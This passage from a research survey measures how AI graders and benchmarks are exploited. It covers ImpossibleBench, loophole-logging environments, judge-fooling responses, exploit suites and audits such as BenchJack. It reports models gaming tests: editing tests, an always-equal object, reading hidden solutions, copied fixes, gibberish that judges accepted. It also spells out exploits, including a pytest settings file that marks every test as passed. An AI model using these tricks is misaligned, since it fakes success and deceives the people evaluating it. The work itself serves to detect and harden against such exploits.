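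GPT-5 judged the Codex and Claude Code submissions well. On the clear problems, it missed no known exploit or shortcut and raised one false alarm. Over all 308 submissions, it missed 2 of the 12 known exploits and shortcuts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. But people had read only the flagged programs and a small sample of the others, so an exploit that every method missed would usually have been counted as honest.

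When exploits are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most reported exploits false unless humans review them. METR's judge for GPT-5 missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, according to Gabor and colleagues. In 789 runs with 18 exploits, a judge with those error rates would correctly flag about 15 exploits and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

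*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. In the one-off version, a test might pass only if a function returns 3 where the description requires 2. The conflicting version adds a second test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both. The model is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if it finds a flawed test. Any pass is therefore an exploit, and the pass rate is the rate of accepted exploits.

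Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran the tests on the developers' real fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any test that either one passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. The 103 problems from LiveCodeBench had no reference solutions, so the team did not check their tests this way, and a few passes there might not be exploits.

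GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. In one conflicting task, where the same value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that compared as equal to any string. The Claude models mostly edited the tests.

Those edits succeeded because agents could change the tests and Zhong and colleagues kept the changes. CAISI's version of SWE-bench would have undone the edits. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and reversed any edits before scoring, the exploit rate fell sharply for Opus 4.1, but GPT-5's equality trick would still have worked. Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero, although models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

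Other changes affected how often models tried to exploit the grader but left the grader itself unchanged. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%.

The 76% figure does not measure GPT-5's rate on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can often earn the same credit legitimately. Gabor and colleagues also object that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected, even though doing so breaks the instruction not to touch the tests.

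Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a known exploit, so the benchmark also shows what share of exploits a transcript reviewer misses. As reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench. On the larger SWE-bench projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case Opus 4 accepted a model's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older code, when the model had implemented the opposite of what the task required. If CAISI's reviewers had missed as large a share as Sonnet 4 did on SWE-bench, the true rate of exploits in CAISI's SWE-bench logs would have been roughly double the reported rate, and still below 1%.

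### Loopholes that record their own use

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in solvable tasks and logged any use of them. Unlike impossible tasks, solvable ones show what a model does when it could succeed honestly. The tasks were 21 text games in which each player had access to a simulated file system. In some games, the files contained the answer. In others, they revealed a bug in the game's code. For example, one bug made a version of the word game Wordle accept a short guess and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, a model could read or alter its opponent's instructions.

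Twelve models played each game in sequences of three rounds, and Roth and colleagues counted the sequences in which a model used a loophole at least once. Averaged over the four kinds of loophole, the rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models could differ more on a single loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences, while five other models never did. One also can't infer intent from a log, since a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

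*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the idea to 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. A script places each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin", and a monitor records every access to them. Five models attempted the tasks with no warning and with each of four increasingly detailed warnings. The table leaves out the warning that hinted at an unnamed information leak.

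| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The behavior counted in the second column is harder to excuse. That column's condition also comes closest to normal practice, since a benchmark designer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet.

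On these tasks, agents used the folder more often when the work was harder. This is a reason against excluding runs with cheating, as METR did for its 71-hour estimate, because the remaining runs would come disproportionately from easier tasks.

The monitor records when a model opens a file, whether or not the grader later accepts its answer. The percentages are therefore closer to a, the attempt rate, than to a × s. Roth and colleagues call them lower bounds on cheating because the monitor can't detect other exploits. They could also overestimate accepted exploits, since a model can open the solution and still fail the task.

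A model's attempt rate also varies between benchmarks, so a rate measured with one kind of loophole can't substitute for the rate on a benchmark that has another. Roth and colleagues also ran every model in the table except Gemini on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each of the four exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie samples. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three, yet it had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench.

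## Exploit suites and the comparison of naive with hardened reward functions

To measure the grader alone, a tester can leave out the model and submit an exploit suite directly. Two studies from 2025 supported the use of such suites by showing that graders that did well on ordinary answers rewarded nonsense during training.

### Accurate graders that rewarded nonsense

Rule-based maths checkers make few false accepts but many false rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, and about 99% of the accepted answers were correct. But the checkers rejected correct answers in unexpected forms, such as "45°" where the key had π/4. On one dataset, they rejected as many as 22% of correct answers for reasons like this. To recover these answers, the team had a small language model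 re-examine every answer the rule-based checker rejected.

They used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, first as released and then fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. The precision and recall below cover only answers that the rule-based checker had rejected.

| | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted answers that were correct) | 68% | 73% |
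| Recall (share of correct answers that it accepted) | 49% | 62% |
| Attack success rate, average over 13 patterns | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| Use in training | reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts | reward left GPT-4o's verdicts behind after about 450 iterations |

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version as part of the grader. With the released version, the model reached an average of 58.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.1% with the rule-based checker alone. With the fine-tuned version, its average peaked at 58.1%. Then the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 sampled problems per checkpoint showed no matching gain. Benchmark accuracy fell and the training run collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters.

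The accuracy figures gave no warning of this, partly because neither precision nor recall is a false-accept rate. If a share c of the answers is correct, P is the precision and R the recall, then

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

A grader that guesses at random has a precision of about c, and random guessing scored 0.17 on this set, so c is about 0.17. At that value, both versions have a false-accept rate of about 5%. Fine-tuning made the grader accept more correct answers but hardly changed how often it accepted ordinary wrong ones.

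To test the weakness directly, Huang and colleagues paired each of about 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer and gave them to ten model graders. The table shows results for four of the graders on some of these kinds of answer. General-Verifier and xVerify are open models that other teams had trained for grading.

| Kind of worthless answer | DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | Fine-tuned | General-Verifier | xVerify 3B |
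|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority for the answer | 21.7% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Gives a made-up justification | 25.5% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 1.1% |
| Symbols without content | 23.6% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitates a system instruction | 1.7% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |

General-Verifier and xVerify 3B both had 90% precision on ordinary answers, but attacks succeeded about 20 times as often against General-Verifier. xVerify gives its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suspect that claims of authority and made-up justifications can disrupt a verifier's written reasoning.

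The DeepSeek version with the higher average rate was the one that failed in training, but the rates for single patterns were less predictive. Random characters were one of the two exploits that the model learned, even though the fine-tuned grader accepted them half as often as the released version did, and training with the released version did not collapse. A likely reason, which Gupta and Joshi give in their survey, is that a repeatable false accept matters in training only if the model can reach the answer that triggers it. Chance is another possible explanation, since each version had only one training run.

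Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also started from a collapsed training run. Their model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a stock phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer. They then submitted ten such responses, each a blank, punctuation or an opening phrase, for every question in five datasets. None of these responses correctly answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is a false accept.

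| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Agreement with humans on ordinary answers (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
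| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The weak relationship between the last column and the others is the more lasting result. For example, Qwen2.5 72B agrees with people more often than Qwen2.5 7B does, but accepts these empty responses five times as often.

The rate at which a grader accepts wrong answers also changes with the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and gave Qwen2.5 72B only the response and the reference answer, its rate on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised its rate on the same problems from 12.8% to 87.6%. Some of the rise from 12.3% to 18.8% in the earlier comparison may therefore come from the prompt, because Huang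 and colleagues gave the question only to the graders that had been trained for grading. The question alone can't make a grader weak, though, because xVerify was given it too.

Zhao and colleagues built a hardened judge, Master-RM, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 160,000 ordinary judgements plus 20,000 first sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled wrong. They checked that these sentences included none of the ten test responses. Multi-sub RM, from another team, uses the same base model and ordinary judgements but not the extra sentences. Its false-positive rate averages 1.1%, so most of the fall from 12.6% came from the ordinary training data. The extra sentences mainly removed the remaining false positives, such as an 11% rate for one opening phrase on a set of general questions.

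### How to build a suite

Huang's and Zhao's teams tested graders one at a time. An exploit suite is more useful for repairing a grader when it compares the naive reward function (the grader as first written) with a hardened version patched against known exploits.

The tester starts with seed tasks whose answers are certain, writes wrong completions for each, and groups them by the check that would catch them. For example, one task might ask for three quarters of 20, which is 15. A completion that mentions 15 in its working but concludes 12 goes in the group that tests whether the grader identifies the final answer. One that concludes 15.2 goes in the group that tests whether the grader's numerical tolerance is too loose. A high acceptance rate in one group indicates which check to add or tighten.

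The suite also needs correct controls, which are right answers written in various forms, such as "15.0", "60/4" or "fifteen". Without them, a grader that rejects every answer would get a perfect score.

The tester labels each completion correct or wrong before any grader runs. The label follows from how the tester made the completion, so it needs no later judgment and nobody can adjust it to fit the grader's verdict. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes the same principle for agents that operate a computer. Its team prepares end states of the computer, determines the correct verdict for each from the request and the starting data, and compares the grader's verdict with the correct one. After revising a task, the team reruns the affected tests against the same requirements.

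Finally, both graders receive the same completions, which gives four possible pairs of verdicts.

| Naive grader | Hardened grader | If the completion is wrong | If the completion is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | refuses | the patch closed an exploit | the patch made the grader too strict |
| refuses | accepts | the patch opened a new flaw | the patch fixed a false reject |
| accepts | accepts | both graders share a flaw | both are right |
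| refuses | refuses | both are right | both are too strict |

Someone who has no labels and looks only at disagreements would miss every flaw that the two graders share.

### Ray's naive and strict graders

Ray built such pairs in June 2026 for three kinds of task: simple arithmetic, calls to software tools in JSON format, and short Python functions. Ray deliberately gave the naive graders bugs that a hurried programmer could introduce. In each of ten runs with different random seeds, both graders scored the same new sample of cases from a larger pool. The naive graders accepted an average of 83.2% of the wrong maths answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none.

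The 95% intervals are narrow (82.4% to 84.1% for maths), but they account only for random variation in which cases each run drew from the pool, not for exploits missing from it.

Ray then added the missing checks one by one.

| Task | Grader after each added check | Wrong completions still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | accepts the first number found | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| | + requires a marked final answer | 28 of 120 (23%) |
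| | + refuses contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 (23%) |
| | + narrow numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Tool calls | checks only that the required fields exist | 437 of 500 (87%) |
| | + checks the tool's name | 374 of 500 (75%) |
| | + checks the values in the fields | 187 of 500 (37%) |
| | + refuses unexpected fields | 124 of 500 (25%) |
| | + refuses duplicate fields | 62 of 500 (12%) |
| | + refuses anything besides the call itself | 0 |
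| Code | runs visible tests, accepts printed text as a result | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| | + requires returned values | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| | + hidden tests | 0 |
| | + checks the function's name | 0 |
| | + time limit | 0 |

The table suggests that the most useful single repair is to the final-answer marker in maths and to the field values in tool calls. But each check's measured effect includes only the wrong answers that earlier checks missed. The check for contradictory answers removed nothing because the completions it could have caught were already gone or needed a different check. It might have looked valuable in a different order. The time limit also protects against programs that never finish, regardless of its effect on the false-accept rate.

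A strict grader can reach zero false accepts by rejecting too much, and only the maths cases include correct answers as controls, 80 in each run. The strict grader rejected about 100 maths completions that the naive grader accepted, the same as the number of false accepts, so it rejected almost none of the correct answers that the naive grader had accepted. The tool-call and code sets have no such controls, so a grader that rejected every completion would have matched the strict graders there. Ray included controls in a smaller code test of 20 HumanEval-style programs. Both graders accepted the 4 correct programs, but the naive grader also accepted all 16 wrong ones, while the strict grader accepted none of them.

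These graders are toys with planted bugs, so Ray also ran 100 of the maths cases through two graders based on existing open-source software, math-verify and the SymPy library.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers refused | Accepted overall | Answers it could parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy-based | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

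All ten false accepts were unmarked answers in prose, which only Ray's stricter rule counts as wrong. The SymPy-based grader avoided them but could read fewer formats. It accepted all 40 correct answers, so the 24 that it couldn't parse were all wrong, and it refused those without examining them. (A third program, the tool-call validator jsonschema, couldn't parse any of its cases, so its rate of zero means something else again.)

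Every correct answer in this set fitted the narrower format, so none was rejected. Real models' answers vary more in format, as shown by the 22% of correct answers that failed in Huang and colleagues' test. A suite can measure how often correct answers are rejected for their format only if its correct controls include the unusual formats that models produce.

### Searching for the flaws

A fixed list of exploits shows that flaws exist but not how easily a search would find them. Ray first changed the surface form of the exploits while keeping the underlying flaw. The share of completions that the naive grader accepted and the strict one rejected stayed high, at 51% for maths, 89% for tool calls and 53% for code. After one round of keeping only the successful exploits and altering them further, the share was 100% for all three. This shows that altered copies of successful exploits still work,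 but the figure isn't comparable with the 83.2% because the loop had discarded everything that failed.

Ray also used two simple search methods to collect reward from each grader. Template search keeps the answer templates that score well and mutates them. The policy-gradient method, a minimal form of reinforcement learning, raises the probability of templates that earn a reward.

| Search method | Task | Reward from the naive grader | Share of those answers that the strict grader accepts | Reward when the strict grader gives it |
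|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Maths | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| Template search | Tool calls | 100% | 15% | 79% |
| Policy gradient | Maths | 97% | 17% | 91% |
| Policy gradient | Tool calls | 100% | 18% | 92% |

With the naive grader, both methods ended up with nearly full reward and mostly wrong answers. Both found correct templates with the strict grader, so they could have found them with the naive one too. Neither method trains a language model, and both choose from templates that already contain the exploits. Ray's experiment therefore supports the claim that reward feedback amplifies an exploit once a model produces it, but doesn't test whether a model would produce one.

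The same limit applies to how quickly exploits are found. Ray reports that two queries were enough to find an exploit in 98 of 100 trials on tool calls and 94 of 100 on maths. If 86.9% of the templates in a pool are successful exploits, two random draws will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.131², or 98%, which matches the tool-call result.

### One grader for each exploit

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a test environment for studying when models start to exploit graders. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with an exploitable grader for each type and one secure grader. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, each exploitable grader accepts the correct solution and its own type of exploit but rejects the other types. If it accepts an incorrect program, researchers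 can therefore tell which flaw the program used. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

Each grader accepts its own exploit by design, so the attack success rate for that exploit type is close to 100% and uninformative. The model's rate of trying the exploit does vary, and EleutherAI measures it with the reward gap, which is the exploitable grader's reward minus the secure grader's. *Countdown-Code* (2026) has a similar pair of rewards in a single arithmetic task, one from a test script that the model can manipulate and one based on whether the mathematics is correct.

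The reward gap included ordinary bugs as well as exploits. Some exploitable graders had weak tests, so they passed honest attempts with bugs that the secure grader caught. These made up many of the apparent exploits in one training run that EleutherAI shows, though later versions of the dataset have fewer such cases. Gabor and colleagues had the same trouble telling ordinary mistakes from exploits with held-out tests. Separating the two in a reward gap requires either reading the programs or comparing the results with those from a suite of honest wrong answers.

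Exploits also appeared more slowly than EleutherAI expected. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned them very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for them. The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. One model family can therefore go through a whole training run while rarely exploiting a known hole in the grader, and another family might still exploit it.

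### The average depends on the mix

The overall false-accept rate of a suite is a weighted average. If a share w of the wrong completions belongs to class k, and the grader accepts a fraction r of that class, then

$$\text{suite rate} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

The tester chooses the weights, although the r values depend on the grader. Ray's tool calls show how much the weights can affect the measured rate. The set has eight kinds of wrong call, so an equal split of 500 completions would give 62.5 of each kind. Each added check removed either about 62 completions or three times that number, which is consistent with an equal split and a naive grader that caught one kind out of eight. The expected rate would then be 7/8, or 87.5%, close to the measured 86.9%. If the set had contained twice as many calls of the kind that the naive grader catches, the same bugs would have produced a rate of 7/9, or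 78%.

Zhao and colleagues' results for General-Verifier on competition maths show how much a suite's average depends on which responses it includes. The verifier accepted a blank response 66.8% of the time and one opening phrase 55.2% of the time, but no other response more than 8.3% of the time. The average over all ten responses is 14%, but it would be 61% over only those two and 2% over the other eight.

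Averages can also rank graders in the wrong order for training. General-Verifier has a lower overall average than GPT-4o (9.7% against 14.6%), but its highest rate for one response on one dataset is 87.0%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. Training moves a model towards whatever earns the most reward, so the highest rate among the exploits the model can reach matters more than the average.

Reporting rates per class solves much of this problem, though a class can still hide differences within it. Huang and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted contentless symbols 5.9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank response, which is much like a contentless symbol, between 27% and 67% of the time, depending on the dataset. The two studies used different prompts and problems, but they also used different symbols. In Zhao and colleagues' own data, General-Verifier hardly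 ever accepted most punctuation marks but often accepted the blank. It is therefore safest to publish the individual cases alongside a class rate.

### A strict grader scored on its own bug list

Ray's strict graders contain a check for each planted bug, and the wrong completions exploit those same bugs. A false acceptance rate of zero shows that the checks work as intended, which is worth confirming because patches often don't, but it is weak evidence about exploits Ray didn't think of. Ray acknowledges this, calling the strict grader a proxy and claiming the zero rate only for the generated cases.

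Some of the other zeros follow from definitions. In the search experiments, Ray counts an answer as correct if the strict grader accepts it. When the strict grader also gives the reward, the gap between reward and correctness has to be zero, even if the grader accepts wrong answers. EleutherAI's reward gap can miss errors in the same way, since a wrong program that passes both the exploitable and the secure grader leaves no gap. The rates over ten seeds are better evidence, because they rest on labels that Ray fixed in advance.

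A fairer test uses exploits that the person who hardened the grader didn't know about. Zhao and colleagues partly did this by keeping the test responses out of Master-RM's training data. The 20,000 examples they added were all opening sentences, so the near-zero acceptance rates for punctuation show some transfer to a different kind of response, but every test response was still short and had no content. Ray's rewritten exploits keep the original flaws, so they can't test for new ones. Zhang's comparison of MBPP's original and extended tests avoids planted bugs but leaves the labels of about half the disputed programs in doubt.

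*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which automates the patching of graders, calls a grader hackable if there is any way for an agent to earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction. No fixed list of exploits can establish that a grader is not hackable by this definition.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the grader for Meta's benchmark of the same name with prepared solutions and also trained a model against it. The benchmark's agents operate simulated phone apps, and the grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the annotators' solution. Details such as which email is being answered must match exactly, while a model judge compares the wording of messages. To test the grader, the researchers altered the annotators' solutions in ways they knew would either keep them valid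 or make them invalid, then checked whether the grader's verdicts agreed.

They also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, with 99% precision and 95% recall, which implies that it accepted only one or two of roughly 300 failed runs. A plain model judge with the same criteria in its prompt had 53% precision and accepted about a third of the failed runs.

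During reinforcement learning, an agent found an exploit in an early version of the grader. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the only state-changing action a successful run needs is sending the message with the answer. The agent learned to fill that message with text that looked like increasingly complex program code and contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on message style and saw no further exploits in later experiments.

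Neither *Gaia2* nor *ARE* (2025), the earlier paper about the same grader, reports whether the team tested the altered solutions before or after discovering the exploit. Both mention the exploit as an example of why graders need testing, which would fit either order. If the tests came first, they clearly failed to catch it; if they came later, the team already knew about it from training. Either way, the team discovered the exploit through training rather than the suite, which is consistent with Froger and colleagues' remark that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". The 450 labelled runs have a related gap because they came from agents that had never trained against this grader and so had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

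## Audits of whole benchmarks in 2026

An exploit suite tests one grader on known wrong answers. A benchmark of 500 tasks can have 500 different sets of tests, so auditors in 2026 began searching whole benchmarks for new exploits, task by task. An attacker, usually a language model told to cheat, submits a completion, and the benchmark's own grader marks it. Since a model told to cheat sometimes solves the task, a reference check has to confirm that an accepted completion was wrong. The benchmark's hackable-task share is the fraction of its tasks on which the grader accepted a completion confirmed to be wrong.

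Results for the same benchmark vary widely. One audit of SWE-bench Verified found 29% of tasks hackable, while another found nearly all of them hackable. For Terminal Bench, which has 89 tasks, published figures range from 15% to nearly 100%. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the attackers knew and how hard they tried.

### One flaw that opens every task

In April 2026, a team at UC Berkeley ran an exploit agent on eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. The team followed in May with BenchJack, a system that automates the whole audit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how BenchJack works and what it found on ten benchmarks.

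BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first installs the benchmark, reads its code, and maps the places where the grader handles anything a tested model could influence. It then compares this map with a list of eight classes of flaw, using ordinary code-scanning tools to help, and records each suspected flaw with its location and severity. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to earn full marks on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions a tested model would have. These rules exclude cheating by the person who submits the results, which is a different problem.

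Four of the eight classes concern poor separation between the model and the grader. The two may share an environment, the grader may run the model's code or rely on output the model could have altered, or the model may have more permissions than it needs. A fifth class covers reference answers that the model can access. The other three concern the marking: judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer, text matching that is too loose, and tests that check something easier than the task.

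| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main flaw behind the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 500 | trusts output the model can alter |
| SWE-bench Pro | software repair | 731 | shared environment, trusts alterable output |
| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 17 | shared environment, trusts alterable output |
| MLE-Bench | machine learning | 75 | reachable answers, gaps in scoring logic |
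| SkillsBench | coding skills | 88 | shared environment |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 89 | shared environment |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 369 | trusts output the model can alter |
| WebArena | websites | 812 | reachable answers, loose text matching |
| NetArena | networks | 5,030 | executes the model's code |
| AgentBench | mixed | 903 | executes the model's code |

The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The score on AgentBench stayed below 90% because its tasks vary so much that the exploit worked on only one group of them.

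On SWE-bench Verified, the tests run in the same container as the model's patch. The grader undoes edits to existing test files, as in CAISI's runs, but keeps any new files. The test program, pytest, loads any settings file with a particular name, and nine lines in that file can change every reported result to a pass.

Those nine lines don't depend on the task. Every task in the benchmark uses the same harness (the software that sets up the task, runs the tests and collects the results), so an exploit of the harness works on nearly every task. If m of a benchmark's N tasks have a weak test of their own, the hackable-task share is m/N. Each further weak task adds 1/N, or 0.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, while a single flaw in the harness raises the share to about 100%, whatever m is.

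BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks, but the number of flaws is a poor guide to the share of tasks that can be hacked, because most flaws affected either one task or every task. The flaws are also less certain than the scores the exploits earned, because an AI agent recorded the flaws during its scan. Wang and colleagues report ten working exploits, one per benchmark, which confirm only the flaws they use. The scores don't need a model judge, because the exploits don't attempt the tasks, so any credit they earn is false.

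Published scores can still be useful when nearly 100% of a benchmark's tasks are hackable, because models may rarely try the exploit. CAISI seldom found successful cheating in its SWE-bench runs. But Wang and colleagues cite a model that cheated more often, IQuest-Coder-V1. Its developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history.

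### Wrong patches that pass a project's own tests

Rajan's audit looked for weak tests in each task and did not attack the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that changed the program's behaviour but still passed the project's own tests. It had no feedback in the first round, but in the second and third it received the logs of its failures, which showed what the tests had blocked. The model calls cost $6.04 in total.

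Rajan started with 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and dropped one whose reference fix could not be made to work. After the first round, 9 of the 49 tasks had accepted a patch, and after the third, 14 had. Rajan also ran a smaller audit of R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training software agents, drawing 20 tasks at random from a set of 4,578 and making one attempt at each. Four attempts gave no usable result because the model call or the patch itself failed. Of the other 16 tasks, four accepted the patch.

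| Audit | Attempts per task | Hackable tasks | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, first round | 1 | 9 of 49 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all rounds | up to 3 | 14 of 49 | 29% | 18% to 42% |
| R2E-Gym | 1 | 4 of 16 | 25% | 10% to 50% |

Rajan gives no intervals for these shares. The ones in the table are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. For an observed share p̂ among n tasks, with z = 1.96, the limits are

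$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 14/49 this gives 0.301 ± 0.123. The intervals overlap so much that the data can't show which benchmark has weaker tests.

Even these intervals are optimistic, because they are valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the benchmark. All 49 audited SWE-bench tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Astropy and the web framework Django, so the interval of 18% to 42% can at best describe tasks like those. The sample therefore does not support Rajan's suggestion that at least 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified is hackable.

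The June 2026 paper calls the accepted patches "Docker-verified incorrect" (Docker is the software that ran each project in an isolated container), but the Docker run established only that the tests passed. A patch was counted as wrong because the attacker had been told to write a wrong one. Rajan's later comparison with the reference fixes, described in the first section, showed that some of the accepted patches had in effect solved the task. Excluding those leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22%, with an interval of 13% to 36%.

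The remaining patches differ from the reference fix, which makes them suspect but doesn't prove them wrong, as the many undecided cases in the PatchDiff study showed. The four R2E-Gym patches in the June count were judged by tests alone. Rajan calls that 25% a lower bound because each task received only one attempt, but that holds only if all four patches were wrong. If one was a real fix, the share for single attempts drops to 3 in 16, or 19%.

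### Do models score higher on hackable tasks?

Ordinary submissions may not benefit from the weak tests that an attacker can exploit. To check whether they do, Rajan took the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared each submission's pass rate on the 14 hackable tasks with its pass rate on the other 35. Rajan compared tasks only within the same difficulty level, which human developers had assigned when the benchmark was created. Rajan then pooled the 134 differences by meta-analysis, a method for combining the results of separate studies.

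On average, submissions scored 14.14 points higher on the hackable tasks (95% interval 11.80 to 16.48), and 123 of the 134 submissions scored higher on them. If wrong patches caused the whole difference, scores on the 49 tasks would be about 4 points too high (14.14 × 14/49). That is close to the 6 points that the PatchDiff study estimated with a different method.

The interval is much too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as independent studies, even though all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks happen to be easy for some unrelated reason, every submission will score higher on them, and adding more submissions won't correct the error. The result can be very precise about these 49 tasks and still be weak evidence about how hackable tasks differ from others in general.

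The size of this effect can be estimated from Rajan's interval, whose half-width of 2.34 points implies a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging 134 independent results divides the standard error of a single result by √134, or 11.6, so the difference for one submission must have a standard error of about 14 points. If every submission had solved the same tasks, averaging would not reduce the error, and the interval would run from about −13 to +41 points. Real submissions differ, so the correct interval lies between this one and Rajan's, and resampling the tasks as well as the submissions would show where.

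Rajan also reports an I² of 0% and takes this to mean that the effect doesn't depend on which models are included. I² measures how much the studies in a meta-analysis disagree beyond chance. Rajan's interpretation may well be right, but submissions tested on the same tasks share any chance effects of task selection, so we would expect their results to agree closely whether or not false accepts are the cause.

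Difficulty is the most obvious alternative cause of the gap. Grouping the tasks by a rough human rating of difficulty removed 45% of the unadjusted 25.64-point gap, and a finer measure might remove more. Rajan considered adjusting for the tasks' average pass rates across models but rightly rejected the idea, because if wrong patches inflate those rates, the adjustment would remove part of the effect under study.

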